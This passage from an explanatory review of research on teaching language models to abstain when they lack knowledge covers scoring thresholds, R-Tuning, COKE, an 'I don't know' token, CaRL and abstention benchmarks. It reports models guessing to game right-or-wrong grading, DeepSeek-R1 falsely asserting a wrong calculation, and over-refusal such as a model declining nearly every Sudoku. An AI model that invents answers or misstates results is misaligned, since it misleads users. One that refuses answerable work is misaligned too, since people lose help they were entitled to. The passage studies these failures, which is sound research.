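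On medical cases, where several diagnoses can be acceptable, this method scored 0.77 for coverage of the right diagnoses. Repeated samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR scored 0.65 and used more than twice as many tokens. But a developer who needs one best answer would lose accuracy, because the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the single-answer model.

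For questions with only one right answer, Puri and colleagues require the confidences to add up to no more than 1, so whatever is left over is the probability that the answer isn't on the list. A model asked for the village clerk's birth year could list three years at 0.02 each, leaving 0.94 for all other years.

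## Training a model to say it does not know

A reader who asks for the village clerk's birth year gains little from a list of three years, each with a probability of 0.02. "I don't know" is shorter and about as useful. To respond this way, a model has to use its confidence to choose whether to answer or abstain, and the right choice depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### When abstaining pays

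Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. The table shows the result for a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right.

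| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

A quiz player might be happy with the second row, while a nurse checking a dose would want the last row or something stricter. Developers who train a model to abstain have to choose a threshold, even if only by picking a reward, whereas a model trained with RLCR outputs a probability and lets readers apply their own threshold.

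### Tests that reward guessing

The first row of the table describes most exams for language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why models still make up answers. (Hallucination is the usual name for a plausible falsehood from a language model.)

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to give false birthdays at least 20 per cent of the time. The bound rests on an old statistical idea, that the share of items seen only once indicates how much remains unseen. Errors aren't inevitable, since a model that always responded "I don't know" would make none. But that model would imitate its training text poorly,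 and pretraining rewards imitation.

The second half of the argument is that later training doesn't remove these errors because leaderboards can reward guessing. Take two models that each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on the other 40 and gets 60 right, while the second guesses and gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the guesser first. If each wrong answer lost a point, the model that abstains would score 60 and the guesser about 28.

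Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of existing tests. (They give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A good model would then answer more questions at a low threshold and fewer at a high one, and testers could check this without asking the model for a probability.

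This analysis shows how a test-taker should behave to maximize its score. It is a weaker explanation of why real models behave as they do, because developers choose their own training rewards, and the paper contains no experiment in which different grading produced a different model. Accuracy tests also don't force developers to build a model that always guesses. A developer could train a model to abstain by default and guess when the prompt asks for its best guess, and the model would lose no points on a test that asked for one. Printing the threshold would help testers distinguish such a model from one that can only guess.

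A more practical objection is that a threshold works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and act on the estimate. When Kumaran and colleagues put thresholds in prompts, GPT-4o was far too cautious, and the thresholds had little effect on Gemma. Even without a numerical threshold, models can fail to follow a simple instruction to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. New grading rules would give developers a reason to fix this, but developers would still need a method.

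Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The ideal penalty depends on how the model is used, so any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Errors also vary in severity, and instead of saying it does not know, a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

### Relabelling the questions a model fails

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to show it examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a pretrained model the training questions and sorted them by whether it answered correctly. Their main method trains the model on the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A variant instead trains the model to abstain on the questions it got wrong, by replacing their answers with phrases such as "The answer is unknown".

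Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on half the topics in MMLU and half of those in ParaRel, which asks for simple facts such as a politician's citizenship. The table shows results per 100 questions for the 13-billion-parameter model, comparing the variant with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The figures are calculated from the accuracies and answer rates they report.

| Test questions | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | Relabelled: right | Relabelled: wrong | Relabelled: declined |
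|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, training topics | 67 | 33 | 38 | 6 | 56 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 42 | 58 | 23 | 7 | 70 |
| MMLU, training topics | 43 | 57 | 24 | 18 | 57 |
| MMLU, new topics | 51 | 49 | 33 | 16 | 52 |

Relabelling prevented many wrong answers but also removed many right ones. On ParaRel's training topics it removed about 28 of each, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the credit for a right one, meaning at thresholds above about 0.5. On the new topics it removed 51 wrong answers and 19 right ones, so it is worthwhile at any threshold above about 0.27.

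Many of the lost answers were ones the model gained from ordinary fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the model got 42 per cent of the questions on ParaRel's training topics right, close to the relabelled model's 38 per cent. Relabelling was based on the questions the model got wrong before fine-tuning, so it probably taught the model to decline some questions it could have learned to answer.

The relabelled model tended to decline questions that the original model got wrong. On ParaRel's new topics, the original model correctly answered 69 per cent of the questions that the relabelled model answered, compared with 34 per cent of all the questions. What the relabelled model had learned about abstaining therefore carried over to topics missing from its calibration set.

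### Labels from the model's own confidence

Marking answers requires knowing the right ones. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, avoid this with a method called COKE:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and its confidence in each answer is the lowest probability among the answer's tokens.
2. If the confidence is above a high threshold, the answer becomes the training label. If it is below a low threshold, the label becomes "Unknow". Questions in between are left out.
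3. Training uses three prompts for each question, which ask the model whether it knows the answer, what the answer is, and whether it is sure. A penalty discourages inconsistent responses.

For example, when the model was asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, its leading answer had a confidence of 0.07, so the label became "Unknow".

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 chat models on TriviaQA and also tested them on PopQA and Natural Questions, whose questions come from real searches. They split each test set by whether the original model had answered correctly. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Kept" is the percentage of the original model's right answers that stayed right, and "avoided" is the percentage of the original model's errors that became abstentions or right answers.

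| Training | TriviaQA: kept | TriviaQA: avoided | Natural Questions: kept | Natural Questions: avoided | PopQA: kept | PopQA: avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 94 | 6 | 89 | 3 | 94 | 2 |
| Failed questions relabelled | 81 | 78 | 46 | 88 | 63 | 84 |
| COKE | 76 | 74 | 56 | 84 | 71 | 83 |

Relabelling by marks worked best on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it made the model lose more than half of its right answers. COKE lost fewer right answers on both new collections and avoided nearly as many errors. With the 13-billion-parameter model, however, COKE had no overall advantage on Natural Questions, because it kept more right answers than relabelling (68 per cent against 54) but avoided fewer errors (70 per cent against 85).

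On TriviaQA, COKE made the smaller model decline 22 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly and get another 2 per cent wrong.

Like output consistency, these labels miss mistakes the model makes confidently, and COKE then trains the model to repeat them. However, at the same level of confidence, Chen and colleagues' trained model declined wrong answers more often than right ones, so it had learned something beyond the token probability. Zhang and colleagues also tried labels that don't require checking whether answers are right, by labelling as uncertain the half of the questions with the most varied answers. In 8 of 12 comparisons, models trained on these labels were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than models trained on labels from checked answers.

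### A special token for missing knowledge

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, build abstention into next-token prediction. They add a token that stands for "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the training target moves from the actual next token to the new one. The share that moves is

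λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the actual token / highest probability given to any token)

Suppose the next word in the text is "Sweden", but the model gives it a probability of 0.1 and gives its top guess, "Norway", 0.4. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the training target is 0.625 for "Sweden" and 0.375 for the new token. If "Sweden" is already the top guess, λ is zero, and a separate penalty discourages the new token. Because of the factor of one half, the target never gives the new token a higher probability than the correct one.

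No one has to write questions or mark answers, and λ is largest when the model is confidently wrong. But the method doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. When several words would be acceptable, a model that predicts a different one from the target gets the same push towards "I don't know" as a model that gets a capital city wrong.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on a billion tokens and tested whether it could complete factual sentences. Precision is the percentage of attempted answers that were right.

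| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA: precision | TriviaQA: right, of all questions | PopQA: precision | PopQA: right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| With a threshold on token probability | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| With semantic entropy | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| With the new token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the model answered about as many questions correctly as before and made far fewer errors. On PopQA, its wrong answers fell from about 65 to 6 per 100 questions, but it also lost 15 right answers per 100, two in five of those it used to get. The two methods that leave the model unchanged lost just as many right answers on PopQA and left more wrong answers. In the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the share of right answers collapsed.

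### Unfamiliar examples set the default

All these methods train a model on some questions it can't answer, in the hope that it will treat others the same way. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why this can work. Three of them had earlier studied how networks without pretraining drift toward a constant guess.

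When a fine-tuning example covers a fact the model learned in pretraining, the model can use that knowledge to produce the answer. When the fact is unfamiliar, the model can't connect the question to the answer, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions are usually like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess", the single response pattern that would do best across all the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples without using the question. They predict that the model will give the same kind of response when it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

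In the example of the obscure films, relabelling would change the default from "English" to "I don't know".

Kang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on several versions of the same data. They drew test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so style could not indicate which ones were unfamiliar. For TriviaQA, they measured a question's unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones.

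In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. On unfamiliar questions, its predictions approached 25 per cent for each letter. They then trained a second model using unfamiliar examples whose answers were half B and half C, and its predictions on unfamiliar questions approached 50 per cent for each of those two letters. On familiar questions, both models still favoured the right letter.

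The TriviaQA experiment had three versions. When trained on correct answers for every question, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When unfamiliar questions were labeled "I don't know" instead, it abstained more as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were put on random questions, it abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar ones. This control shows that the labels have to be on unfamiliar questions for the model to learn when to abstain.

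Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, a guess could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 60 per cent, and the model increasingly abstained.

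Long answers are harder, because a biography can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues trained a language model using a reward model, a separate network that scores each text for factual accuracy. Reward models also guess when a subject is unfamiliar. One that was trained on texts from another company's model tended to overrate texts about unfamiliar subjects, because its training data included true statements that it had no means of checking. Another was trained on samples from its own base model, which were mostly wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so it gave such texts low scores by default. With this more cautious reward model, 64 per cent of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53 per cent with the other reward model and 47 per cent after supervised fine-tuning alone.

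#### What this means for signalling extrapolation

These experiments bear more directly on extrapolation than most tests of confidence signals, because the familiar and unfamiliar questions come from the same source and differ in whether the model has learned the answers. They suggest that a model has some internal signal that a question is unfamiliar, and that fine-tuning can teach it how to respond to that signal. The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to be a default response of this kind. A developer who fine-tunes a model only on correct answers, including ones it has no way of knowing, trains it to respond to the same signal by guessing.

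But Kang and colleagues define unfamiliarity by the model's failures and did not search its pretraining data, so a misconception the model learned from thousands of documents counts as unfamiliar. They also note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar. For example, the default may not take effect when a question is about a minor paper by a famous researcher.

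Later results support the practical claim. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on correct answers left the 7-billion-parameter model almost unable to abstain, while relabelling the questions it had failed made it avoid most of its former errors, even on collections it had not trained on. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on new information can at first reduce hallucinations and later increase them. Neither result tests the mechanism. That would require changing the content of the unfamiliar examples while keeping everything else fixed, and Chen and colleagues had no control with random labels.

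### Giving up after a failed attempt

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer exception to the result on reinforcement learning. It also gave two models a neutral reward for abstaining, but the reward made almost no difference for one of them.

Guan and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It needs no outside facts, and more numbers make it harder. Models often respond to hard versions with what the researchers call futile reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, gave an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed it equals 0.3. In tests, Qwen3-32B attempted puzzles it usually failed in 20 per cent of cases, and declined puzzles it usually solved in only 3.4 per cent.

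Their method, Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning (CaRL), gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.5. The difficulty is that a model can learn from the reward for refusing only if it sometimes refuses. CaRL therefore creates refusals from failures:

1. The model attempts each puzzle 16 times.
2. For every wrong attempt, the program keeps the reasoning and removes the final answer.
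3. It adds an apology and has the model summarize how far it got.
4. The rewritten attempt enters training with a reward of 0, next to the original with −1.

The model thus sees that, after the same unsuccessful reasoning, stopping earns more than inventing an answer. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,000 Countdown puzzles, then tested them on new ones and on Sudoku. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results as percentages of all puzzles. These follow from the paper's accuracy and its "futile rate", the share of unsolved puzzles on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. (The paper also lists refusal rates, but for Sudoku these are several points too high to fit its other columns.)

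| Training of Qwen3-8B | Countdown: right | Countdown: wrong | Countdown: declined | Sudoku: right | Sudoku: wrong | Sudoku: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 26 | 14 | 47 | 47 | 6 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64 | 36 | <1 | 43 | 48 | 9 |
| Neutral reward for refusing | 63 | 37 | <1 | 45 | 48 | 8 |
| Imitation of right answers and refusals | 59 | 7 | 34 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| CaRL | 61 | 3 | 36 | 46 | 23 | 31 |

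The second row directly supports part of Kalai and colleagues' argument. When a refusal earned no more than a wrong answer, training nearly eliminated refusals on Countdown. The third row shows that correcting the incentive may not be enough. The 14-billion-parameter model did learn from the neutral reward, cutting its wrong answers on Countdown from 29 to 7 per cent, but it improved little on Sudoku.

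This result probably differs from Kang and colleagues' because the smaller model refused too rarely during training for the reward to have much effect. Rewards also have little effect on confidence values that a model rarely states.

CaRL reduced wrong answers without losing many right ones. The largest drop in right answers was 6 percentage points, for the larger model on Sudoku. Imitation did well on Countdown, the training task, but led the model to refuse nearly every Sudoku, a failure that a developer testing only on Countdown would have missed.

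Puzzles are a favourable case because a model can check whether its expression reaches the target, whereas it can't check a birth year by thinking longer. Guan and colleagues therefore leave open-ended factual questions to future work, but they did test the smaller model on the science questions in GPQA, which require some factual knowledge. Accuracy fell only from 59.9 to 58.3 per cent. Wrong answers fell from 40 to about 23 per cent, as inferred from their reliability score, which counts a refusal as half a right answer. This suggests some transfer beyond puzzles, although a model may also be able to notice that its reasoning has gone wrong on a science question.

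Two other methods adapt the reward to what the model can do. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, first estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly and gives a larger reward for abstaining where that chance is low. If the model starts to abstain too often, the method lowers that reward. *KARL* (2026) instead uses the model's answers during training to estimate what it can answer correctly, so the reward changes as the model improves.

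### How released models behave

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets in which a model should sometimes decline to give a definite answer. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced the ability to abstain by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training targets.

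That finding fits the incentive argument, since developers usually train reasoning by rewarding right answers. Reasoning models may still detect that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that they represent solvability internally but don't abstain. If so, training would need to connect an existing signal to the response, as CaRL does by rewriting failed attempts.

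AbstentionBench includes questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or depend on outdated information. A model can often recognize these cases from the wording, whatever its training data covered. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline such questions, then ask for clarification or name the missing information. This is useful, but a question about the village clerk is complete and has an answer, so it calls for a different kind of abstention.

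*AA-Omniscience* (2025) comes closer to testing for missing knowledge. It consists of factual questions across many fields, and its main score penalizes wrong answers. When it launched in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent each. Their hallucination rates, measured only on the questions they failed to answer correctly, were 64 and 81 per cent respectively.

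Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39 right. GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers and declined to answer about 12 questions, while Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers and declined about 22. The two would tie in a ranking by accuracy. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, Grok 4 would score about 0 and GPT-5 about −10.

Accuracy and restraint also varied independently across models. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer questions correctly than the leading models but had a low hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that such a model could suit systems that search whenever it lacks an answer. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are better evidence that a model can have one ability without the other than of which model guesses least today.

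### Ignorance, policy and missing data

A chatbot may decline to answer because of its developer's policy or because it doesn't know the answer. For example, policy may stop it from giving a private person's home address, which may well be in its pretraining data, while it may decline to give a clerk's birth year because it doesn't know it. An evaluator who counts both as abstention could credit a cautious model with self-knowledge it doesn't have. Tests based on harmless trivia or puzzles largely avoid this problem, because policy gives the model no reason to decline.

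The wording matters too. Zhang and colleagues' relabelled data included phrases such as "It is impossible to know" and "There is no public information available". These are claims about the world, and they are false when only the model lacks the answer, whereas "I don't know" would be true. For example, when asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, their model responded that it was impossible to know, although the answer is Paris.

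None of these abstention studies checks whether the answers to its test questions were missing from the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues say that comparing their questions with the pretraining data would be more rigorous, but they did not do it because it would take too much computation. Their closest substitute is a set of 2,078 questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo. The 13-billion-parameter model trained with their main method declined to answer 98 per cent of these, compared with 2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The pretraining data presumably contain nothing about a Leogoteo, so the questions do test unfamiliar material, but a model could pass by declining every question that contains a strange name. To rule that out, the test would also need questions about real animals with equally strange names, including some animals that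 the pretraining data describe.
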